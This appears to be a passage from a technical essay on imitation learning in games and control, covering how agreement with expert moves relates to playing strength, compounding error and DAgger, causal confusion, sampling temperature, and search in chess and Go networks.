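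An evaluator can greatly overrate a player that chooses the same moves it does. A player who always chose Rybka's preferred move would have an average loss of zero, which Regan's formula converts to a rating of 3571. Yet Regan and Haworth estimate that Rybka plays at about 2650 to 2700 at the depth they used. The formula was designed for human players, not for copies of the engine, but the same bias could affect a policy trained on the evaluator's own moves or scores. A policy stronger than the evaluator may instead be underrated, because some of its best moves will count as errors. Testing with an engine that played no part in training, and searching as deeply as possible, reduces the first bias, but reducing the second requires a much stronger engine.

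An engine may prefer one move to another even when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to say that a person who chose the lower-rated move made a mistake. Anderson and colleagues used tablebases to avoid this problem, but tablebases only cover positions with very few pieces.

Even perfect information about best play doesn't give a move's exact loss in the performance difference lemma, because that loss depends on how the expert and the actual opponent would continue. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two moves that both keep a draw, one of which leaves the opponent with much harder problems. Neither is a blunder by the tablebase, but the move that sets harder problems wins more often against people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in the results of human games from positions that engines assess as equal, so an equal evaluation doesn't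 always mean even chances for human players.

### When higher agreement means fewer costly errors

Agreement is still useful. A network that gets better at predicting experts usually improves on decisive positions too, as probably happened with the Go networks of different sizes. The same patterns that help it predict a routine developing move may help it detect a threat. In Regan and Haworth's table, players with higher agreement also lost less per miss, so agreement correctly showed that they played better but understated by how much.

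*Chessformer* compares small networks that were trained on Leela's moves and differed only in how they represented the relationships between squares. The best version agreed with Leela's moves 1.9 percentage points more often than a network with a standard representation. It also scored 3.2 points higher in puzzle accuracy and played 83 Elo stronger without search. Chess puzzles usually have one move that works, so the puzzle result suggests that the network improved in decisive positions as well as routine ones.

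This reasoning fails when a change improves some kinds of prediction much more than others. In the invented example with 40 decisions per game, raising agreement by one percentage point adds 0.4 matches per game. If the extra matches are all on routine decisions, they raise the probability of winning by 0.08 percentage points, but if they all prevent 30-point errors, they raise it by 12 points.

Several ordinary changes can affect agreement and strength differently. Information about recent moves can help a network guess which of several equally good moves a player will choose, which may be why move history improved AlphaGo's agreement much more than its strength. Training on weaker players can raise agreement with their mistakes. Adding search can prevent tactical blunders while making routine moves less like a human's. Changing how a trained network picks its moves can also matter, since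 ChessFormer's gains came from a small share of positions. In such cases, an evaluator needs to measure average loss or have the system play games to find out whether it has become stronger.

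## What held-out expert games do not test

Held-out positions come from games in which experts chose the moves. When a trained policy plays, its own moves help determine which positions come next, and some of these may be unlike anything in the experts' games. Agreement on held-out positions therefore doesn't measure how well the policy plays after its own mistakes. Average loss on the same positions has the same limitation because, by the performance difference lemma, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's is a sum over the positions that the policy reaches.

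Held-out games can also fail to reveal a policy's reliance on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the expert's choice without being reasons for it. Such a cue works equally well in training and held-out games because experts played both, but it may fail once the policy chooses the moves itself.

### How one error leads to others

Suppose a policy has learned to drive from an expert's recordings. While the car is on course, the policy makes an error with probability 1% at each step, and the drive lasts 50 steps. If the policy repairs each error at once, the car spends 0.5 steps off course on average. Now suppose that it never recovers, because the expert never left the road and the recordings don't show how to get back. The car is then still on course at step t with probability 0.99^t, and the average number of steps off course is

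Σ (1 − 0.99^t) = 50 − 39.1 = 10.9, with the sum running from t = 1 to t = 50.

A test on held-out recordings would show 99% agreement in both cases. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

| Steps in the task | Steps off course if the policy repairs errors at once | Steps off course if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 114.3 |

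Without recovery, doubling the length of a short task almost quadruples the time off course, because a longer task leaves more time for a first error and more time to spend off course afterwards. Researchers call this growth "compounding error." Many tasks fall between the two columns. For example, if the car had a one-in-five chance of getting back on course at each later step, it would spend about 2.2 of the 50 steps off course.

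### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

The reasoning is short when the expert always makes the same choice in a given situation. The learner follows the expert's path exactly until its first error, so the probability that it makes any error in T steps is at most Tε. After an error, it can incur an extra loss of at most 1 per step, or T in total, so its expected extra loss is at most T²ε.

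For the 50-step drive, the bound is 25, more than twice the 10.9 calculated above, because it treats every error as if it came at the start. The bound is still tight in the sense that quadratic growth does happen in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own last prediction. With an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes in 50 steps.

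The growth is slower when errors are easy to repair. Suppose the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and no single error adds more than u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε. In driving, u is small if the driver can correct a slight drift within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if the car can go over a cliff.

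For networks that imitate human players, these bounds are too loose to be useful. A Go network with 55% agreement has an error rate of 0.45 by this definition, so Tε is 45 over 100 of its own moves, while a player can lose at most one point in a game. They are loose because they allow for the possibility that any disagreement is disastrous, whereas most disagreements in board games are harmless. The bounds do explain why a low error rate on recorded situations doesn't guarantee good performance in long tasks where mistakes are hard to recover from.

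### DAgger

More recordings of the expert may not help with compounding error if they all show the same well-handled situations. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, instead collects the expert's choices in situations that the learner gets into. Ross and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded choices.
2. The policy performs the task, and the researchers record the situations it reaches.
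3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The researchers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the combined set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner's choices in step 2 affect which situations enter the data, but the training target is always the expert's choice. The expert can also make some of the decisions in the early rounds, because a poor policy might otherwise spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

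Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the situations it reaches itself, close to the best that any single policy of the same type could achieve on the collected data. Its shortfall relative to the expert then grows as uTε instead of T²ε. The proof assumes unlimited recordings in each round and a training loss with suitable mathematical properties. If no policy of that type can imitate the expert well, DAgger can't remove the remaining error.

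The team tested the method in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the steering labels, about 1,000 per lap. Ordinary imitation did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

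In Super Mario Bros., ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching obstacles, so its recordings did not show how to get past one from right beside it. DAgger added those situations to the training data. Its best version, in which the expert's share of the decisions halved after each round, travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. A version in which the learner made every decision after the first round averaged 2,980.

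The improvement is smaller when the learner's output has little effect on its next input. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when the program was trained with the correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger.

DAgger's main drawback is the amount of expert time it requires. At five decisions a second, 15 rounds in the kart game take about 50 minutes to label. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, which would take a person more than five hours at the same speed. Its expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so labelling took only computing time. A strong Go player who spent 20 seconds on each position would need more than 80 hours to label 15,000 positions, far fewer than the 27.4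 million that Maddison and colleagues trained on. An engine could label positions much faster, but the system would then learn from the engine's choices as well as the experts'.

Labelling can also be difficult or dangerous. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that a person may have to give rapid control commands while the learner controls the machine. The person then can't see the effects of their own corrections, feedback that skilled drivers normally rely on. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy creates.

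### How much the length of a task matters

Plain imitation often works well in long tasks despite the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues found that it gave excellent results on the benchmarks commonly used to test solutions to compounding error. They concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to reveal the problem, and described when it appears.

If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data can bring its error rate close to zero, leaving little to compound. Otherwise, some error will remain, and its effect depends on how well the experts' recordings cover the situations the learner reaches. If no situation is more than C times as common in the learner's attempts as in the recordings, the extra cost is at most TCuε. For the 50-step drive, with C = 4 and u = 1, this limit is 2, compared with 25 from the quadratic bound. If the learner can't represent the expert's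 policy and also reaches situations the experts never visited, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless an expert can supply labels for those situations.

Spencer and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the problem without asking experts for more labels. They use a simulator to find which situations the learner tends to reach, then correct during training for the difference between those situations and the recorded ones. This only works if the experts also reached the learner's situations at least occasionally.

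Game records from a public server probably meet that condition better than recordings of careful driving. Players of all ranks make mistakes, and both sides then play on from the resulting positions. Training on every rank and then setting the rank input to 9 dan, as Maddison and colleagues did, may have an extra benefit, because weaker players' games contain more of the poor positions that a network can create. The team didn't test this, and a network trained on such games can still reach unfamiliar positions.

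Foster, Block and Misra (2024) strengthened the theoretical case for plain imitation by showing that training with log-loss can eliminate the effect of task length in some settings. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) contrast that result with their own, much less favourable one for continuous actions in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.

The favourable result is consistent with the quadratic bound. The bound takes the error rate per step as given, but that rate can fall as the task gets longer, because the same number of demonstrations then contains more decisions to learn from. Suppose the policy uses one rule throughout the task, can represent the expert exactly, and has an error rate ε that is inversely proportional to the number of decisions. Doubling the task length T then halves ε, so T²ε only doubles. The highest possible total cost also doubles,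 so the bound stays the same as a share of the maximum. In a game worth one point whatever its length, the bound on the expected loss would not grow. A policy that had to learn a separate rule for every step would not benefit, because longer demonstrations would also give it more rules to learn.

Log-loss suits this argument because it adds up over a whole attempt. If an expert always makes the same choice in a given situation, the log-losses over one demonstration sum to the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would make all the same choices as the expert. If this sum averages 0.05 across demonstrations, the policy follows the expert from start to finish with a probability of at least e^−0.05, or about 95%.

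Networks trained on human games are far from that level. The small Maia-3 network's log-loss of 1.387 per move adds up to about 55 over 40 moves, so this simple guarantee can't rule out that errors compound badly in chess. The figure isn't evidence that they do, though, because much of the loss presumably reflects real variation among players, which no policy can remove.

### Continuous actions

Chess moves are discrete, so a policy can match the expert's move exactly. The angle of a robot's joint or a steering wheel can take any value in a range, so a learned policy will almost always be slightly off. If any difference counts as an error, the policy's error rate is close to 100%, and a bound based on that rate is useless. Researchers therefore measure how far the policy's action is from the expert's.

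Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A deviation that grew by 10% at every step would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Exponential growth can occur even in some systems where disturbances fade quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The result applies when the expert and the learner both respond smoothly and predictably to the situation, and also when the learner adds the same amount of random noise in every situation. Changing the training method doesn't help if the resulting policy is still of this simple kind.

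The proof uses two possible versions of the system, each with its own expert. It assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and can't try them out. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which version is real. A policy that does nothing would be safe in both versions but would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates the experts closely makes at least one version unstable, so small errors grow there.

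More complicated policies can avoid the problem in these systems. Some robot policies choose a short sequence of actions and carry it out before observing again, which is called action chunking. Others use diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into an action. In a simulation of one of these systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary imitation accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time helped further. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy because the system settled down without help. The team designed the system to be difficult, so this result doesn't mean that typical robots would do better by doing nothing.

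The expert's data can also strongly affect how much errors compound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors compound only to a limited extent under plain imitation if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations and the expert keeps the system stable. If the system itself may be unstable and the demonstrations lack that spread, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns from demonstrations alone.

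These results make it risky to apply evidence from board games to robots. Two robot policies may have equally small errors on held-out recordings, yet one policy's errors may fade while the other's grow.

### The last move in Go

In Go, a strong player often answers the opponent's last move close to where it was played, so the location of that move is an excellent clue to the next one. But the location is not in itself a reason to play nearby, and sometimes the better choice is to play elsewhere, which Go players call tenuki.

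Move history makes expert moves much easier to predict. Including it raised the agreement of AlphaGo's imitation network with expert moves by 7.1 percentage points. Clark and Storkey's network matched 44.4% of expert moves without move history. David Silver, who worked on the network of Maddison and colleagues, guessed that Clark and Storkey's would have matched close to 50% with it.

The 2016 essay *Training AlphaGo's Policy Network* explains how information about the last move can distort a network's play. Choosing a point near the last move is the most reliable way to match an expert, so a network trained to predict experts learns to do that and misses the right time to play elsewhere.

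An invented example shows why training only weakly corrects the habit of answering nearby. Suppose experts answer nearby in 70 of 100 positions and play elsewhere in 30. A network that always answers nearby, and finds the expert's exact point in 60% of those 70 positions, gets 42 matches. If it also learned to recognise all 30 positions where experts play elsewhere, it would still have to choose among points all over the board. If it found the exact point in a fifth of them, its agreement with experts would rise by only six percentage points, even though knowing when to play elsewhere could decide many games.

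Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of their network's input for two reasons. They wanted to find out whether a network could learn to judge a position, and including past moves would have weakened that test by revealing the experts' judgement. They also expected the last move's location to be a less reliable guide when the network played its own games. In the training games, an expert had chosen the last move, so its location was usually important, but a weaker opponent's last move might be poor, and replying nearby could waste a turn.

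Go programmers debated the use of move history as an input after Maddison and colleagues announced their results on a mailing list. Aja Huang, a member of the team, defended it as important because so much of Go consists of local answers. Another programmer, Stefan Kaitschick, called using the last move "a kind of self-delusion" and suggested that a network that predicted well without it would be more robust. Petr Baudis replied that people use the last move too, especially when they read out a sequence of moves and replies.

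As in chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. But the last move shows where the position has just changed, so a player with limited time would do well to look there first for threats.

The available results suggest that giving a network the move history does less harm overall than Clark and Storkey feared. Maddison and colleagues' network received it and still won 97% of its games against GnuGo. The history also made AlphaGo's imitation network slightly stronger, although the gain was small given how much its agreement with expert moves rose, and the network may still have replied too often near the opponent's last move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which also receives the move history but learns from self-play. Self-play training counteracts overuse of the history, since needless local replies lose games.

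### Causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion (or causal misidentification) when a policy fails because it mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. In their main example, a camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone brakes. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn from the pedestrian, and it drives better.

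A policy can agree closely with the expert and still fail completely. If the driver in a set of recordings brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. Its agreement is 99%. But when the policy drives, it repeats its own previous action, so a car that starts with the brake off will never brake. Repeating the previous action can also produce robots that never start moving.

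De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some also received the expert's previous action as input, displayed as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The ones that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they had a lower held-out loss but scored worse in play.

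They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues for two policies that drive a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the policies received the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction score (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

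The policy with history predicted the expert better than the policy without it, but drove only a little over half as far. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The margins of error for interventions and collisions are wide, so those results are less convincing than the distance. The experiment doesn't identify which part of the history made the policy drive worse.

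Spencer and colleagues accept that such failures happen but dispute the explanation. They argue that the learner in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues could see everything that mattered, so it would have learned the right rule with unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough model. They attribute the failures to a limited learner relying on a clue that was accurate in the recordings but became unreliable once the learner's own actions affected it. For example, if the learner brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, which leads it to keep braking.

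*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats causal confusion as a special case of hidden confounding, where a factor the learner can't see affects both its input and the expert's action. In the driving example, the hidden factor is the hazard that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. However, the paper notes that the earlier practical studies implicitly assumed such factors were visible or contained in the observations.

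The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. If the camera shows the pedestrian, more varied demonstrations and a better model may be enough to fix the policy. If it doesn't, the policy will keep relying on the light no matter how many recordings of the same kind are added, and fixing it requires a better camera or information from outside the demonstrations.

### Testing for a shortcut

An evaluator can test whether a policy relies on a suspected shortcut by changing that cue and keeping everything else the same. In the driving example, the evaluator would edit the image to turn the brake light on or off and leave the road unchanged. An expert would make the same decision either way, so if the policy's decision changes, the policy is using the light.

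In Go, the evaluator could keep the stones fixed and change which one the input marks as the last move. Players can often reach the same position by making their moves in a different order, so many such inputs would be realistic. Reporting agreement separately for expert moves near the last move and far from it would also help. A network that rarely plays far from the last move would score poorly on the distant moves, even if its overall agreement was high.

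These tests can show that a policy relies on a cue, but not that relying on it does harm. The edited input may cause errors just because it is unfamiliar. To measure the harm, an evaluator can train a second policy without the cue and have both perform the task. The cue is harmful if the policy that has it predicts the expert better but performs worse, as in the Pong and driving experiments.

Training a separate policy for every possible set of inputs would take too long, because n inputs give 2ⁿ sets. The simulated Hopper robot has 14 inputs, which give 16,384 sets. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network to work with any set by hiding a random selection of inputs at each training step. They then ran it with different inputs hidden and used the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs helped. In Hopper and the simpler control task MountainCar, this identified the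 true causes after tens of runs.

The method needs a reference score, which may not exist. De Haan and colleagues therefore also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the different sets of inputs led to different choices. This took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not work, but using the reward did. The team's explanation was that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward, even in situations the learner reached itself.

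## Choosing how the trained system picks its moves

A program can sample its moves from a trained network's probabilities, always play the most probable move, or search ahead with the probabilities as a guide. This choice can change a network's strength by hundreds of Elo points without changing its agreement score, because evaluators calculate agreement from the most probable move.

### Sampling and temperature

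Sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 60% of experts play A, 30% play B and 10% play C, a blunder that loses at once.

| Temperature | A | B | C (blunder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 32.6% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.07% |
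| Near 0 (greedy play) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row ranks the moves in the same order, so top-1 agreement is the same throughout. The rows differ in how often the policy blunders, and even rare blunders add up over a game. A policy that gives a losing move a 1% probability at each of 40 decisions will play at least one such move in 33% of its games. If the policy gives two sound moves probabilities of 69% and 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the blunder's probability to about 0.02%, and fewer than 1% of games then contain one.

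Sampling at temperature 1 makes games varied. It also reproduces the spread of human choices, including mistakes, so it suits a sparring partner better than a program built to win.

The temperature can also depend on the position. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) used self-play to further train a chess network that had first learned from Leela's search results, not from human moves. The network estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, and they set the temperature to the entropy of those three chances. This entropy is close to 0 when the result is nearly certain and about 1.1 when all three are equally likely. In one endgame, only one of 24 legal moves gave checkmate. The network gave that move a probability of 68.7%, so sampling at temperature 1 would have missed the mate almost a third of the time. Under their rule the temperature was 0.008, which made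 the mate practically certain. In a balanced opening position it was 0.89, which hardly changed the probabilities.

The rule controlled play only during training. When the team tested the finished networks with greedy play, the networks trained with the rule were stronger under two of the four training methods and weaker under the other two. The rule also needs an estimate of the result, which a policy trained only on expert moves doesn't provide.

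### Greedy play as a majority vote

An imitator that samples at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert when all the experts have equal weight, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Greedy play can beat the best expert because it picks the move with the most support among the experts, which amounts to a vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues prove that if greedy play does better than the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

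A vote can help even with a single expert. Suppose a player finds the best move 70% of the time and otherwise moves at random. The best move is then by far the player's most common choice, so a greedy imitator always plays it.

Greedy selection can also combine the strengths of specialists. For example, a system might learn from three players, one perfect in openings, another in middlegames and the third in endgames, who each choose randomly among 20 legal moves in the other two phases. In any position, the best move has an average probability of (1 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 37%, while every other move has about 3%. A system that always picks the most probable move therefore plays perfectly throughout the game, but it matches its teachers' moves only about 37% of the time.

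### When most experts make the same mistake

A vote removes errors only if they differ from one expert to another. If six of ten experts find the best move in a position and the other four make four different mistakes, the vote picks the best move. If six make the same mistake and four find the best move, the vote picks the mistake.

| | Mistakes differ | Six share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 60% | 60% |
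| Best move found when sampling | 60% | 40% |
| Best move found with greedy play | 100% | 0% |

Agreement with expert moves is the same in both cases, but greedy play is always right in the first and always wrong in the second, so lowering the temperature improves play in the first and worsens it in the second. An opening trap that catches most players is an example of the second case.

An evaluator with a chess engine can find out which case is more common by comparing the average loss of the policy's top moves with that of moves sampled from the policy. Without an engine or game results, the evaluator can't tell from the recorded choices whether the majority was right.

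Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 10 million paragraphs of this writing. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

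The vote works here because about 20 experts give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. A correct answer would therefore match a randomly chosen expert only about 20% of the time. But the experiment made the experts' errors independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it.

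They describe another way to outperform the experts, which works even when the experts share errors, as long as they appear in the data more often where they are competent. Suppose player A finds the right move in 80% of sharp positions and 40% of quiet ones, and player B does the reverse. On an equal mix of the two, each is right 60% of the time. If A supplies 90% of the records of sharp positions and B supplies 90% of the quiet ones, the recorded moves are right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of positions of each kind. An imitator that samples at temperature 1 matches that rate and so beats both players. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes equal weights in every position.

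In a second experiment, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. Game records may contain some of this effect because chess players partly choose their positions through their openings, but they can't leave a game when it reaches an unfamiliar endgame.

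### Networks that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the voting effect in chess with their ChessFormer networks, each trained on the games of Lichess players rated below a set limit. The training text gave each game's result only after the last move, so the result couldn't help the network choose moves.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At temperature 1 neither exceeded its rating limit, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its limit at any temperature.

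To see where the improvement came from, the team took 100 games that the 1000 network had played at the low temperature against Stockfish's level 1. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after each. The low-temperature moves were better by 2.15 percentage points on average. The gain was large in only a few positions, exceeding five points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

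The figures are better evidence about which moves improved than about how many more games the network would win. Over the network's 38 moves in an average game, the 2.15 points would add up to 82, which is impossible for a player that still lost more games than it won. Stockfish's estimates assume strong play after each move, but in these games both sides often lost what they had gained.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed because the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. But those positions come almost entirely from openings and endgames, and three data sets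 can't establish the cause. All three networks also played at roughly 1500 or below, which may partly reflect their size (50 million parameters) and the need to work out the position from the text of the game.

The Maia networks show a similar pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, at low temperatures, the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems clearly weaker than those players, except in the fastest games. This fits the idea that weak players lose mainly through varied mistakes, which a network avoids by favoring the most common move. Strong players also calculate ahead, and a network that picks a move without doing so may be unable to reproduce the results.

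### How search uses a policy

Monte Carlo tree search adds calculation to a trained policy. It builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The program estimates who is winning there and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move on the path. After the simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

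At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · π(a | s) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, π(a | s) is its probability under the policy, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number that tried a. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. The constant c controls how strongly the policy influences the search.

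Suppose 25 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.50 and 19 tries. Move B has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.60 and 5 tries. With c = 2, A's total is 0.80 and B's is 0.77, so the next simulation follows A, the move that people prefer. With c = 0.5, the totals are 0.58 and 0.64, so it follows B, the move with the higher average value.

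The method requires an estimate of who is winning. Allie, the Maia networks and AlphaGo all learned to make this estimate from game results, so when they search, their strength no longer comes only from imitating moves. An evaluation function fitted only to expert moves can also guide a search, as Bonanza's did in shogi, although Bonanza used a different search method.

### Allie against strong players

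Zhang and colleagues, who developed Allie and are not the ChessFormer team, tested the same network with and without search in games against people on Lichess. The table lists agreement alongside performance ratings against players rated around 2500.

| System | Agreement | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia* | 51.6% | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 55.7% | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations for every move | 55.9% | 2318 |
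| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 2528 |

Adaptive search raised Allie's agreement with human moves by 0.2 percentage points and its performance rating by 392 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, those ratings correspond to expected scores of about 11% without search and 54% with it. Maia* agreed with human moves about four percentage points less often than Allie but performed as well as Allie did without search.

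These ratings are uncertain because strong opponents were probably scarce. Even if the games were spread evenly, with about 187 per rating group, each rating would have a margin of error of 50 to 80 points. The difference between sampling and adaptive search is too large for this uncertainty to explain. The comparison with Maia* is less certain. If Maia* played its top moves while Allie sampled, that could explain why Maia* kept up with Allie despite predicting moves less accurately.

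Greedy play helped Allie less than search did. A greedy version with its rating input fixed at 2500 performed at 2260 against the 2500-rated players, 124 points better than sampling, but it was still too weak for experts, losing 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. It was also too strong for beginners, performing at 1799 against players rated around 1100, while the sampling version, which adjusted its rating input to each opponent, performed at 1134.

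Adaptive search spends more simulations on moves that a person would think about for longer. Allie learned to predict moves, results and how many seconds a player takes over each move, and its time predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the real times. The number of simulations is the predicted time multiplied by a constant, rounded down, and the team chose the constant so that the average number of simulations was 50. If the average predicted time were 4 seconds, the constant would be 12.5. An obvious recapture with a predicted time of one second would then get 12 simulations, and a difficult decision with a predicted time of 16 seconds would get 200.

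Even 200 simulations is very few compared with the tens of thousands or more that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for several games, uses per move. But with the same total computation, adaptive search performed 210 points better than a fixed 50 simulations per move. This is probably because a few decisions determine most games, and people tend to slow down for them. Several opponents complained that adaptive search blundered late in the game and paused for a long time when only one move made sense.

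The overall agreement figure also does not show that adaptive search predicted moves better than the plain policy for players rated 2300 and above, who made up only part of the test set.

### Search that stays close to human play

Search can raise agreement or lower it, depending on how strongly the human policy holds it back. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that adding search with a standard engine's settings made Maia much worse at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues repeated the experiment with settings that gave the policy more influence. They used an earlier proof that this kind of search approximately maximises

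Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · (distance between π and the human policy),

where π is now the policy that results from the search, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Raising c raises λ, which keeps play closer to the human policy.

The experiments used 50 simulations per move with three Maia networks and with a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Each network predicted the moves of the kind of players whose games it was trained on.

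| Setting | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

In every column, agreement first rises and then falls as the policy loses influence. The best setting was c = 5 for the 1100 players, with a gain of only 0.2 points, and c = 2 for the 1900 players, with a gain of 1.1. Stronger players presumably look further ahead, so a search that can override the policy's top move comes closer to how they choose.

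Strength rose with agreement over most of this range. Some of the settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of their games against the same network without search, a difference of at least 380 Elo. Both sides sampled at temperature 1 in these matches, so the plain network would sometimes play weak moves that search tends to make less likely. Greedy play without search might therefore have provided part of the same advantage.

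In the board game Diplomacy, search made a program stronger but no better at predicting human moves. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't apply directly because the seven players write their orders at the same time, so Jacob and colleagues developed a different search method with the same kind of penalty for departing from human play. With a fairly strong penalty, their program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did, but it scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when each played against six copies of the policy.

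With a much weaker penalty, the program predicted people's moves less accurately than the imitation policy, but it still beat search with no penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Success in Diplomacy depends on cooperating with the other players, so a program that stays closer to human conventions may cooperate more easily with players who follow them.

### Predicting the strongest players

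Current results suggest that calculation is important for predicting human moves only among the strongest players. *Matilda* starts with the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely. Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network trained on human choices uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Among blitz players rated above 3000, agreement with the players' moves rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Below 2800, log-loss improved by less than 1%.

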